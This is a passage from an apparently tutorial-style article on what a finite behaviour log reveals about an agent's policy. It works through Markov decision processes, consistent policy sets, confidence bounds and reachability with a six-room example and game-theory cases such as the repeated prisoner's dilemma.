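# How much of an agent's policy a finite behaviour log determines

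## What a policy is and what a log records

A policy specifies, for every situation an agent could face, the action the agent would take or the probability of each action. A behaviour log records only the situations that came up and what the agent did in each. The question is what such a log implies about what the agent would do in other situations.

The question arises whenever someone judges an agent by its record. Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to copy an expert. Engineers have used it with recordings of human pilots to help build autonomous helicopters, which may face situations that the recordings don't include. A diplomat who has watched a rival government through ten quiet years wants to know how it would behave in a crisis. Both the engineers and the diplomat have a finite record and want a rule that also covers situations outside it.

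### States, actions and environments

The usual model of an agent that makes repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. In Puterman and Chan's (2022) *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state (the situation it is in) and picks one of the actions available there. The system then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The environment is whatever determines those probabilities. Computer scientists also use the word "agent" for inanimate things, such as a retailer's stock-control software.

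In a small example from the textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems*, the agent is a country. The state is the country's technological level, which can be high, medium or low. The action is the year's investment in technology, which can be 2 billion, 1 billion or half a billion dollars. From the medium level, investing 2 billion raises the country to the high level with probability 3/5 and otherwise leaves it at medium. Investing 1 billion always keeps it at medium, and investing half a billion drops it to the low level with probability 3/5.

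Now suppose the country starts at medium and invests 1 billion every year, so it always stays at medium. After fifty years its log holds fifty identical entries, and none of them shows what the country would invest at the high or low level.

Puterman and Chan define a "state" as all the relevant information the agent has when it chooses. Someone reading a log has only an observer's description of the situation, which can leave out things the agent reacts to. If the government in the example spends more before elections, but the log records only the technological level, two entries can look alike even though the government faced different situations.

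### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in how they select an action and in what information they use to select it. These two differences are independent, so there are four combinations.

A deterministic policy always takes the same action given the same input. A randomised policy gives each action a probability, so a deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has all the probability. Suppose the country's record covers ten years, all at medium, and shows the middle investment every year. A deterministic policy that chooses the middle investment at medium always produces this record. A randomised policy that chooses it with probability 0.9 produces the same record with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an observer would need much more data to tell the two policies apart.

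An agent can also randomise in more than one way. It can pick each action at random when it has to choose, or it can pick a complete deterministic policy at random before it starts and then follow it. *Markov Decision Problems* gives a special case of a theorem by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, which shows that for every policy of the first kind there is a random choice of the second kind that gives every possible trajectory the same probability, and vice versa. So a log from one trajectory cannot reveal which way the agent randomised.

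A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy can use the full sequence of states and actions up to the present. *Markov Decision Problems* calls memoryless policies "stationary". Puterman and Chan use "Markovian" for a wider class, in which the agent ignores the past but may follow a different rule at each time step, and keep "stationary" for policies that use one rule throughout. From here on, a policy that changes with the time step counts as history-dependent, because the length of the history determines the time step.

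History-dependent policies form a much larger class than memoryless ones. A deterministic memoryless policy is a lookup table with one row per state, so the number of possible tables is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state. For the country, that is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for every history. By the third year, the country's history contains three levels and two past investments, which gives 3^5 = 243 combinations (the environment makes some of them impossible), and each further year multiplies the number by nine. Puterman and Chan remark that such policies generally can't be implemented over long horizons, because the storage they need grows exponentially. This growth also makes the policy harder to determine from a log. A log that covers all three levels would complete the table of a deterministic memoryless agent, but it would fill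 in only a small fraction of the entries for an agent with memory.

### What goes into a log

A trajectory is one continuous run of states and the actions the agent took in them. The log is the finite record of state-action pairs that the observer holds, and it comes from a single trajectory unless stated otherwise. Researchers in imitation learning usually have more than one trajectory. For example, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) assumes a dataset of many trajectories, each an independent run of the same expert.

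The log doesn't contain rewards, the numbers that measure how well each step went for the agent in a full Markov decision process. It records the action the agent chose, but not the probabilities behind that choice. The observer may or may not know how the environment works. Rajaraman and colleagues treat these two cases as separate problems, one in which the learner knows the transition probabilities and one in which it has only the recorded runs.

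What the log can reveal about a memoryless policy is easiest to see from the probability of a trajectory. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. The probability of a run that starts in s₁ is

P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

and so on to the end of the run. The environment contributes the p terms. The policy contributes the π terms, and there is one of these for each step the agent took. A state that never came up has no term in the product at all. One can therefore change the policy's entry for an unvisited state in any way one likes, and the log stays exactly as probable as before. Rajaraman and colleagues make this point about deterministic experts, and they build a proof on the same fact: in states the learner never saw, it has no information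 about the expert and can only play something arbitrary. (Their policies may follow a different rule at each time step, which makes things harder still. Seeing the expert in some state at step 3 does not show what it does in that state at step 7.)

To conclude anything about an unvisited state, we need a further assumption about how the agent's behaviour there relates to its behaviour in the recorded states.

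### Strategies in game theory

Game theorists have long called the same object a strategy. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a player's strategy as a function that assigns an action to every history after which it is that player's turn to move. These histories include ones that the strategy itself prevents from occurring.

In a game from the textbook *Sequential Games* (2026), a referee puts a dollar on the table. Player 1 can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If she leaves it, the referee adds a second dollar, and player 2 can take both or leave them. If player 2 leaves them, player 1 has the same choice with three dollars, and then player 2 has it with four. If player 2 leaves the four dollars, they go to player 1. A strategy for player 1 must specify what she does about the first dollar and what she would do about the three dollars if the game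 got that far. "Take, then take" and "take, then leave" are therefore different strategies, but both end the game at the first move whatever player 2's strategy is, so a spectator would record the same thing for either.

In Slantchev's version (*National Security Strategy*, 2014), the USSR can threaten the United States or keep quiet. If it makes a threat, the United States escalates or backs down, and the USSR then chooses between the same two responses. A strategy for the USSR must therefore specify three choices with two options each, which gives eight strategies. Four of them begin with keeping quiet, and under all four no crisis occurs. Slantchev argues that the unused choices still matter, because whether a threat is worth making depends on how the United States would react, which depends on how it expects the USSR to respond. The USSR may therefore keep quiet because of what would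 have followed a threat.

Theorists disagree about what these unused entries represent. Osborne grants that "strategy" is a poor word, since in ordinary speech a strategy is a plan, and nobody plans for situations that the plan rules out. For now, he suggests reading the extra entries as plans for mistakes. For example, I intend to take the dollar, but if I leave it by accident, I will take the three. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, offer another reading, in which the entries are the other players' beliefs about what this player would do if she departed from her plan. They acknowledge that this makes it awkward to speak of a player choosing her strategy, since people do not normally choose what others believe about them. Rubinstein (1991) had already argued, in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, that the conventional interpretation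 of "strategy" does not match the way theorists apply it, and that an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan and the considerations that make the plan optimal.

The choice of reading matters to someone holding a log. If the unused entries are only other people's beliefs, then a question about what the agent would do in an unvisited state is a question about those people. *Sequential Games* distinguishes a strategy as the player's own contingent plan from a strategy as a full description of how the player would behave given any information. The two coincide for a player who would always carry out her plan. The second sense is the one that fits a policy. It applies most naturally to a machine, because a program that accepts an input will do something with it, whether or not that input ever occurred. It applies less naturally to a government. The USSR in Slantchev's game may never have decided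 how to respond to an American escalation, and the description then covers what it would have ended up doing, even though nobody had yet decided it.

Theorists who want to find a good policy need not worry about this. *Markov Decision Problems* acknowledges that a strategy contains a lot of irrelevant information, but keeps the full definition because the alternative is clumsier to write down. The observer of a log, however, is asking about exactly the policy's entries that make no difference to the run.

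### An agent in six rooms

Two examples will serve for the rest of the discussion. The first is an agent that moves among six rooms. In each room it can take action a, b or c, and the observer knows where each action leads:

| Room | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | room 2 | room 6 | stays in room 1 |
| 2 | stays in room 2 | room 3 or room 4, with equal chance | stays in room 2 |
| 3 | room 1 | room 1 | room 1 |
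| 4 | room 1 | room 1 | room 1 with probability 0.9, room 5 with probability 0.1 |
| 5 | room 1 | room 1 | room 1 |
| 6 | room 1 | room 1 | room 1 |

The state is the room. The log, from one trajectory that starts in room 1, has six entries:

(1,a), (2,b), (3,a), (1,a), (2,b), (4,c)

The agent went from room 1 to room 2, where action b happened to take it to room 3. It returned to room 1 and made the same two choices again, and this time b took it to room 4. In room 4 it chose c. The log ends with that choice, so the observer does not know which room came next. Rooms 5 and 6 do not appear in the log.

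### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

The second example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperating is what the encyclopedia article *Game Theory* calls a strictly dominated strategy. But both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

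In the repeated version, the same two players play round after round, and before each round both know all earlier moves. The log covers five rounds, and both players cooperated in every one. The observer wants to know one player's policy, which is what that player does in the first round and after every possible sequence of earlier moves.

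## Finding every policy that fits the log

A deterministic, memoryless agent is the easiest to infer. Its policy is a lookup table π that assigns one action to each state. A table fits the log if it assigns the logged action to every logged state, so that π(sₜ) = aₜ for every pair (sₜ, aₜ) in the log.

An observer can run this test without listing any policies. The observer starts with an empty table that has one row per state and reads the log from the first pair to the last. For each pair, the observer enters the logged action if the state's row is empty, and moves on if the row already holds that action. If the row holds a different action, the observer stops, because no deterministic memoryless policy fits the log. If the log ends without a clash, every consistent policy shares the filled rows, and the empty rows can hold any action.

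### The structure of the consistent set

A filled row allows one action and an empty row allows any action, regardless of the other rows. So if each state has k actions and u states are unvisited, k^u policies fit the log. If the number of actions varies, the count is the product of the numbers of actions in the unvisited states. The country that invested 1 billion at the medium level for fifty years never reached the other two levels, so 3² = 9 of its 27 policies fit, the same nine that would fit after one such year.

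Adding pairs to a log can shrink the set of consistent policies but never enlarge it, because a new pair can only add a condition. Each pair from a new state divides the number of consistent policies by k, and repeated pairs leave it unchanged. If the same policy produced two logs, it must be in both consistent sets, so the observer takes their intersection. Machine-learning researchers call the set of hypotheses consistent with the data a version space.

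Even unlimited data of the same kind would not fill the empty rows. At best, it would show exactly how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that two memoryless policies with the same frequencies visit the same states and behave identically in them, but the theorem does not constrain what they do in other states.

### Nine policies in the six rooms

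With three actions available in each of six rooms, there are 3^6 = 729 deterministic memoryless policies. The log records action a in room 1, b in room 2, a in room 3 and c in room 4. It has no entries for rooms 5 and 6, so any of the three actions is possible in each, and 3 × 3 = 9 policies fit the log.

We can also measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Identifying one of 729 policies takes log₂ 729 = 9.51 bits. Identifying one of the remaining nine takes 3.17 bits, so the log supplied 6.34 of the 9.51 bits. Each of the four filled rows contributed 1.58 bits, and the second visits to rooms 1 and 2 contributed none.

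Cutting 729 policies to nine sounds like a lot of progress, but for a question about room 5 it is no progress at all. Three of the nine policies take a there, three take b and three take c, which are the same proportions as before anyone read the log. (Whether the agent could ever get to room 5 is a separate question.)

### Why likelihood cannot choose among them

Rajaraman and colleagues define the same kind of set for their time-dependent policies. Given a dataset D of expert runs, their set Π_mimic(D) contains every deterministic policy that takes the expert's action at step t in every state that some run visited at step t. They need the set because behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state, and even perfect reproduction leaves the policy's behaviour elsewhere unspecified.

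They also note that all the policies in this set have equal likelihood, because unvisited states don't affect the probability of a log. In the six rooms, action b in room 2 led once to room 3 and once to room 4, each with probability 1/2. Everything else in the log was certain under a consistent policy. The log therefore has probability 1/4 under each of the nine consistent policies and zero under each of the other 720.

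Maximum likelihood, a standard method, chooses the hypothesis that makes the data most probable. Here nine policies tie, and, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, the method has no rule for breaking the tie. A thousand more visits to rooms 1 to 4 would not break it either, because they would lower all nine likelihoods equally.

For a Bayesian observer too, any preference among the nine policies has to come from something other than the log. The observer multiplies each policy's prior weight by the likelihood of the log under that policy, which is the same for all nine. If one of them began with twice the weight of another, it still has exactly twice the weight afterwards.

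### Wider classes of policy

The number nine rests on the assumption that the agent's action depends only on the room. If the action may also depend on the time step, the table for six steps has 6 × 6 = 36 entries, one for each room at each step, and the log fills six of them. The other 30 are free, so 3^30 policies fit, or about 200 trillion.

Suppose the action can depend on the whole sequence of rooms so far. The agent's own past actions add nothing, since a deterministic policy and the rooms already determine them. If any room could follow any room, including itself, there are 6 possible sequences of length one, 36 of length two and so on up to 46,656 of length six. The policy then has 55,986 entries, and the log again fills six of them.

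| What the action may depend on | Entries in the table | Entries the log fixes |
|---|---|---|
| The room | 6 | 4 |
| The room and the time step | 36 | 6 |
| The whole sequence of rooms | 55,986 | 6 |

In the two wider classes, every logged step fills a new entry, so the log supplies 9.51 bits instead of 6.34. But the observer has far more to learn, and can no longer assume that the agent will repeat on one visit the choice it made on the last.

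Engineers who use histories to choose actions face the same difficulty. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a method that finds recorded stretches of behaviour similar to the present one and continues them. The paper assumes that a compatible history identifies the expert's next action, but notes that the recordings may still not cover every history the learner will encounter.

All three classes contain policies that fit the log perfectly, so fit alone can't determine which class to use. But only the memoryless class could have failed to fit. No time step or history occurs twice in a single trajectory, so a policy with a clock or a full memory can fit any log. A memoryless policy fits only if the agent takes the same action every time it returns to a room. The agent returned once each to rooms 1 and 2, and repeated its earlier action both times. An agent that picked each action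 at random would have done this with probability 1/9, so the log is weak evidence for the memoryless class.

### When no memoryless policy fits

Suppose the log has one more entry. Action c in room 4 took the agent back to room 1, where this time it chose b. The log now contains (1,a) twice and (1,b) once, so no deterministic memoryless policy fits it.

*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) defines a conflict as a contradiction between observations that no model of the target class can express. A conflict therefore depends on the class, so the observer can remove it by widening the class or by doubting a log entry. Here the observer can do this in at least six ways, which lead to different predictions about the agent's next visit to room 1.

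| Explanation | What would fit | Next choice in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent randomises | a with probability 2/3, b with probability 1/3 | more likely a |
| The agent has memory | b after room 4, otherwise a | depends on the previous room |
| The agent follows a clock | a at steps 1 and 4, b at step 7 | could be anything |
| The state description is too coarse | a with the lights off, b with the lights on | depends on the lights |
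| The recorder made an error | a every time | a |
| The agent changed | a up to step 6, b from then on | b |

**Randomisation.** If a memoryless agent chooses at random in room 1, neither the previous room nor the step number should help to predict its choices. Checking this takes many visits, and we have only three. For randomising experts, Rajaraman and colleagues analyse MIMIC-EMP, a policy that copies the recorded frequencies in states that appear in the log and picks uniformly among all actions in other states. Applied to the rooms without a time index, it would take action a in room 1 with probability 2/3. No other fixed probability makes the three recorded choices more likely, but they still have a probability of only 4/27, or about 15%. The deterministic rule "b after room 4, otherwise a" gives them a probability of 1.

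Comparing how well policies with and without memory fit the log favours those with memory, because a richer class nearly always contains a rule that fits better. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that policies given the last 24 steps matched the recorded actions more closely than policies given only the present step, but could perform worse when acting on their own. The policies with the longer history may have learned to repeat the previous action, which usually resembles the next one. A closer fit is therefore weak evidence that the agent uses memory.

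The evidence for human demonstrators is better. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used recordings of people performing 90 simulated robot tasks. They trained a system on half of the recordings to predict the next 20 actions from a single observation (camera images and joint positions). On the other half, they compared how well observations of different ages predicted an action. The observation from ten steps earlier worked best, and every earlier observation less than 18 steps old worked better than the current one.

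If people had responded only to the current observation, an older one could not have contained more information about their action. Ten steps are half a second in these simulations, so the delay is plausibly just reaction time. The argument holds only if the recorded observation includes everything the person responded to, however. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues that human experts inevitably depart from memoryless behaviour, but the reasons it lists include latent preferences and other unrecorded information as well as earlier observations. The log alone may not be enough to distinguish memory from a missing variable.

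A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and a clock must choose the same action whenever the same state comes up at the same step. Ruling out this kind of policy requires at least two trajectories, because each step occurs only once in a run.

If a policy can randomise as well as use a clock, the observer has to look at whole runs to tell some policies apart. Lazzati and colleagues imagine an agent that starts somewhere on a line of states, picks left or right at random, and keeps going in that direction until it reaches an end. When the observer pools many runs, the states in the middle show both directions. A policy that randomises at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state and the step number, can reproduce exactly how often each state-action pair occurs at each step. But an agent following that policy will sometimes turn round before reaching an end, which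 the original agent never does. The observer can't detect this difference from the pooled counts, but could detect it from a single run that contains a turn.

The log may describe situations too coarsely, leaving out something the agent responds to, as with the government that spent more before elections. *Chronos* (2026) treats this problem in robot manipulation, where two histories can end in identical camera images and joint readings but the expert acts differently after each. A rule can map readings to the expert's actions only if the expert acts the same way after every history that ends in a given reading.

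An observer can try to resolve the conflict by recording more about each state, such as whether the lights were on. If the conflict also disappears in new data, the extra variable probably matters. But if the observer adds the exact time to every state, no state will ever recur. This rules out conflicts, but it also makes every future situation an unvisited state.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a related statistical test for the environment. It checks whether the earlier history helps predict what comes next once the present state and action are known. If it does, the recorded state leaves something out. The test can miss the lights in room 1, however, because the agent may respond to them even if they don't affect where each action takes it.

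We can use the map of the rooms to check for a recording error. From room 1, action a leads to room 2 and action b leads to room 6. If the next entry in the log is in room 6, the agent did choose b. If it is in room 2, somebody wrote down the wrong action or the wrong room. The log in our example ends too soon to tell.

Without a map, researchers usually rely on repetition. In automata learning, a program reconstructs a machine's rules by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. When the outputs are noisy, the standard approach is to repeat each input several times and take the majority answer. Ferreira and colleagues instead store all the observations in one place and revise them when they conflict. In their noise experiments, this learned the right model 95.5% of the time, against 79.5% for the standard approach. Someone with a finished log can't repeat any inputs and has only the repetitions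 that happened to occur.

**A change in the agent.** Ferreira and colleagues offer two rules for choosing between two conflicting observations: keep the most frequent, which makes sense for noise, or keep the most recent, which makes sense if the machine has changed. In room 1, the first rule restores a, which leaves the original nine policies. The second rule puts b in the table, which leaves nine policies, none of which is among the original nine.

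If the policy really changed, the agent should have taken action a on every visit before some date and action b on every visit after it. Our three entries fit that pattern, but a single mistake on the last visit would produce the same entries. Observing the agent's next few visits to room 1 would help more than studying the first three further.

### Bounds for randomised policies

If the observer decides that the agent randomises, consistency needs a new test. One possible test keeps every policy that gives the log a positive probability. It excludes only policies that give some logged action a probability of zero, so even a policy that takes a in room 1 once in a million visits passes.

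We have to compare policies with each other, because requiring a fixed minimum probability for the log doesn't work either. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each of 100 steps gives every possible record a probability of 2^−100, so any sensible minimum would exclude its policy no matter what the agent did.

We can exclude a policy if another policy makes the log more than 20 times as probable. Suppose the agent has visited a state n times and chosen action a every time. A policy that always takes a gives these choices a probability of 1, the highest possible. A policy that takes a with probability p gives them a probability of p^n, so we keep it if p^n is at least 1/20, which means p is at least 0.05^(1/n). This minimum is 0.05 after one visit, 0.74 after ten and 0.97 after a hundred.

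The same number is the 95% lower bound from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard exact method for proportions. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that the method keeps every value of p that a test at the chosen level would not reject. (The two-sided version splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval, which lowers the bound after ten visits to 0.69.) The 95% means that, whatever the true p is, at most 5% of logs with n visits will give a bound above it.

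One visit to a state shows which action a deterministic agent always takes there. If the agent is randomised, it takes 299 identical choices in a state to raise the 95% lower bound on the probability of that choice to 0.99. The log therefore hardly constrains a randomised agent, even in the rooms it visited. In the original six-entry log, the lower bounds are 0.22 for the logged actions in rooms 1 and 2, and 0.05 for those in rooms 3 and 4. Once we add (1,b), room 1 has two a's in three visits, and the 95% lower and upper bounds on the probability of a are 0.14 and 0.98.

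These figures are also a little too high, because each covers only one action in one state that the observer chose beforehand. To cover everything at once, the observer can divide the 5% among all the state-action pairs, as Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) do in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The six rooms have 18 such pairs, so ten identical choices give a bound of 0.56 instead of 0.74, and a hundred give 0.94.

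Observers with a prior can set a threshold on posterior weight, which is the prior weight multiplied by the likelihood. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The second policy stays because 0.09 is more than 5% of 0.99, and the third is removed because 0.01 is less than 5% of 1. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true policy, which the user has to estimate.

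### When the agent's choices determine the number of visits

So far n has been fixed in advance, but in a real log it depends on what the agent did. An agent that takes action c in room 1 stays there and adds another visit, while one that takes action a moves on to room 2.

This can distort simple averages. Imagine a room where action a brings the agent straight back and action b takes it away for good. The agent chooses each with probability 0.5. Every log from this room consists of zero or more a's followed by one b. Half of the logs contain only the b, a quarter contain one a and one b, and so on. The share of a's in each log, averaged over all the logs, is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, although the true probability of a is 0.5.

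Statisticians know this effect from experiments in which earlier results determine what to sample next. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows that sample means in such data can be systematically too low, and *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) notes that the bias also distorts conventional confidence intervals.

However, the observer can't just correct every estimate upwards. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) distinguishes the bias averaged over all possible outcomes from the bias given the outcome that occurred, and the two can have opposite signs. In our room, every log with five visits contains four a's and one b, so the share of a's is 0.8, which is too high.

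The likelihood of each policy stays the same whatever brought the agent back to the room, because it is still the product of the probabilities of the choices. But the observer can lose the guarantee that the method fails at most 5% of the time. Kueffner and colleagues study a closely related problem, in which a program samples an environment until its estimates of the transition probabilities look precise enough. They prove that if the program keeps recomputing a standard interval, such as Clopper–Pearson, after every sample indefinitely, then for some true probabilities at least one interval is certain to miss the true value. They found that most earlier work on the problem mistakenly ignored this effect.

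The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at the same time with probability 95%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) proves that such a series remains valid at any random time, even one chosen after looking at the data. *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) lists random numbers of visits to state-action pairs among the cases that need one.

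We can build a confidence sequence from the rule we already have by adding one restriction. *Universal Inference* (2019) excludes a value once the likelihood ratio against it exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% guarantee. The rival in that ratio must predict each choice from earlier choices only, so it can't be picked afterwards to fit the whole log.

"Always a" meets this condition if the observer names it in advance, so the bound 0.05^(1/n) still holds for an unbroken run of a's. The bound can exceed the true p only after a run so long that p^n is below 0.05, and the probability of such a run is below 0.05 however the visits come about. But a single b rules out this rival and leaves the observer with no bound.

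Another rival starts with every value of p equally plausible and updates after each choice. This rival, from a family that Kueffner and colleagues describe, still gives a bound when the record is mixed. After n straight a's, the ratio test then requires p to be at least (1/(20(n + 1)))^(1/n), which is lower than the previous bound.

| Visits, all showing a | Lower bound, rival "always a" | Lower bound, rival that updates |
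|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Both columns apply to an agent that uses the same probabilities each time it returns to the state. If its probabilities can depend on the whole history, the agent uses each entry in its policy at most once, so the lower bound for a logged action stays at 0.05 or less however long the trajectory is.

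## Sorting unvisited states by whether they can still arise

The nine deterministic memoryless policies that fit the six-room log differ only in rooms 5 and 6. If the agent can never enter one of those rooms, the differences there will never affect what it does. An observer who knows where each action can lead can check whether the agent can enter either room.

### The procedure

The observer builds a list of the states that can occur, working outward from the start.

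1. Put the initial state on the list.
2. Take a state from the list. If it occurs in the log, follow only the logged action. If it does not, follow every action available there.
3. Add every state to which those actions can lead, however unlikely it is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.

In the six rooms, the list starts with room 1. The logged action there is a, which leads to room 2. In room 2 it is b, which leads to room 3 or room 4. From room 3 the agent returns to room 1. In room 4 it takes c, which usually leads to room 1 but sometimes to room 5. Room 5 isn't in the log, so the observer considers all three actions there, and all of them lead back to room 1. The list is now complete. Room 6 is not on it because only action b in room 1 leads there, and every consistent policy takes a in room 1.

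The nine policies therefore form three groups, one for each action in room 5. The three policies in a group differ only in room 6, so they'll behave identically for as long as the agent runs. Policies from different groups will choose different actions the first time the agent reaches room 5 by chance.

Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem*, define the reachable part of a game in the same way, but for one strategy at a time. It is the smallest set that contains the start of the game, the strategy's own choice at each of the player's positions in the set, and every reply that the other players or chance could make. An observer with a log has to cover many policies at once, so step 2 follows every action in an unvisited state, and the resulting list can be longer than the list for any single policy. Suppose that action b in room 5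 led to room 6. The procedure would then list room 6, but only the three policies that take b in room 5 could get there. Those three would now behave differently from one another, while the other six would still form two groups of three, making five groups in total.

The observer can also work backwards from a single state of interest. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) uses graph search to find every state from which the agent cannot reach a target, whatever it does. When a state consists of many variables, the observer may not need to examine states one by one. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives an example in which an agent makes parts and assembles them. If there is too little material to make two of the parts, their status can never change, and neither can the assembly of a third, so the observer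 can rule out every state in which any of them has changed.

Planning researchers require a policy to cover only the states it can reach. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) calls a policy closed if it supplies a next step in every reachable state except goals and dead ends. The four logged entries for the six rooms are not closed, because the agent can reach room 5, which has no entry. Adding any action for room 5 closes the policy, even though the row for room 6 stays empty.

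The list can depend on the starting point. For a question about the rest of the present run, the observer should start from wherever the agent may be now, which is room 1 or room 5 after the last logged action. Here the list stays the same, because the agent always comes back to room 1. If the agent had left a building for good, it could return to that building's rooms only in a new run.

Whether an unvisited state can still arise also depends on the class of policies considered. A randomised policy that takes b in room 1 half the time would produce the two logged a's with probability 1/4, so the observer can't exclude it. Room 6 can arise under that policy.

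### When the transitions are unknown

For this procedure, the observer needs to know only where each action can lead, not how likely each outcome is. Without a map, the observer has only the transitions in the log, which show that the agent can reach rooms 1 to 4 but don't rule out others. Action a in room 1 led to room 2 both times the agent took it. If it led to room 6 one time in ten, the probability of not seeing this in two tries would still be 0.81.

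Statistical model checking, a branch of computer science, faces the same problem. Its methods estimate unknown transition probabilities from samples and guarantee that the result is probably approximately correct (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, *What Are the Odds?*, 2024). *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) points out that a guarantee about an unlimited future requires some prior information about the system. Its method requires only p_min, the smallest probability of any possible transition.

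Knowing p_min helps because n tries of the same action in the same state miss a given possible next state with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. To keep this probability no higher than δ, we need at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min) tries. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses this threshold. For δ = 0.05, it is 29 tries if p_min is 0.1, and 299 if p_min is 0.01. The six-room log contains at most two tries of any action in any room.

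Even a very long log records no actions taken from an unvisited state. If the agent can enter room 5 and nobody knows where the actions there lead, any room could come next, including room 6.

### Strategies with the same outcomes

Game theorists sort strategies in much the same way. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) gives two definitions of equivalence and uses "information set" to mean a group of positions that a player can't tell apart when she moves.

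- Two strategies are behaviourally equivalent if they leave the same information sets of the player within reach and choose the same actions there.
- Two strategies are realisation-equivalent if they produce the same play against every possible combination of moves by the other players and chance.

Kuhn proved that the two definitions always agree. An observer can therefore compare two strategies' entries to establish that the strategies will never produce different outcomes, without trying them against every opponent.

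In the dollar game, "take, then take" and "take, then leave" are equivalent, which reduces player 1's four strategies to three. For larger games, Pasteris and colleagues count the reduced strategies by adding over the player's own options and multiplying over the situations in which the other players could then place her. If the USSR in Slantchev's game keeps quiet, it has nothing further to decide, so that option contributes one strategy. If it makes a threat, it needs a response to escalation and a response to backing down, with two options for each, so the threat contributes 2 × 2 = 4. Its eight strategies therefore reduce to five.

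If we treat the rooms as a player who moves by chance, the three groups of policies are equivalence classes of this kind. But policies can fit the same log without being equivalent. A policy that takes a in room 5 and one that takes b there both fit our log, because by chance the agent never entered room 5, but they aren't equivalent, because it could have. Strategies that always get the same payoffs may not be equivalent either, since they can get them by different routes, and a log records the route.

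### Kuhn's theorem

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a lottery over complete deterministic strategies, and a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each information set. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state Kuhn's 1953 theorem in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches every position in the game with the same probability as the mixed strategy does. Perfect recall means that the rules let players remember everything they knew and chose at their earlier moves. Foo and Schipper note that most textbooks prove only that perfect recall implies this equivalence between strategies.

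We build the behaviour strategy one information set at a time. At each one, we keep only the strategies in the lottery that allow play to get there, and set the probability of each action to the share of their combined weight that takes it. Suppose player 1 in the dollar game draws "take, then take" with probability 0.5, "leave, then take" with probability 0.3 and "leave, then leave" with probability 0.2. She takes the first dollar with probability 0.5. Only the last two strategies allow her to face the three dollars, so she takes them with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If every strategy in the lottery took the first dollar, none would allow her to face the three dollars, and we could set her probability of taking them to any value.

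The theorem fails for a player who forgets. Suppose she chooses left or right twice, and no longer remembers her first choice when she makes the second. A lottery between "left, left" and "right, right" gives each a probability of 1/2, so she never goes left once and right once. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that no behaviour strategy can achieve such a distribution. A behaviour strategy draws separately at each choice, so if she sometimes goes left and sometimes right at each, she will sometimes do one of each.

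A memoryless agent also can't tell a second visit to room 1 from a first. Suppose it picks one of two action tables at random before it starts, one that assigns a to room 1 and one that assigns c. It will then take the same action on every visit to room 1, so if an observer sees both a and c there in one run, the agent can't have randomised in this way. An agent that draws an action separately on each visit could reproduce this behaviour only by remembering its first choice. A single run therefore leaves open how the agent randomised only if the agent may have used its history.

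### What an entry for an unreachable state means

*Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) defines strategies so that they omit every situation that the player's own earlier choices rule out. It notes that this corresponds to Rubinstein's "plan of action". Rubinstein argues that game theorists need more than such a plan.

Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, make the argument with a story about a woman on a diet who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. The baker, who doesn't know which way she will go, decides whether to pay to spray the smell of fresh bread outside the shop. If the woman walks past, she then decides whether to buy a bun. A strategy that begins with the detour must still specify whether she would buy a bun with the smell in the air and whether she would without it, even though these choices go beyond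 her plan.

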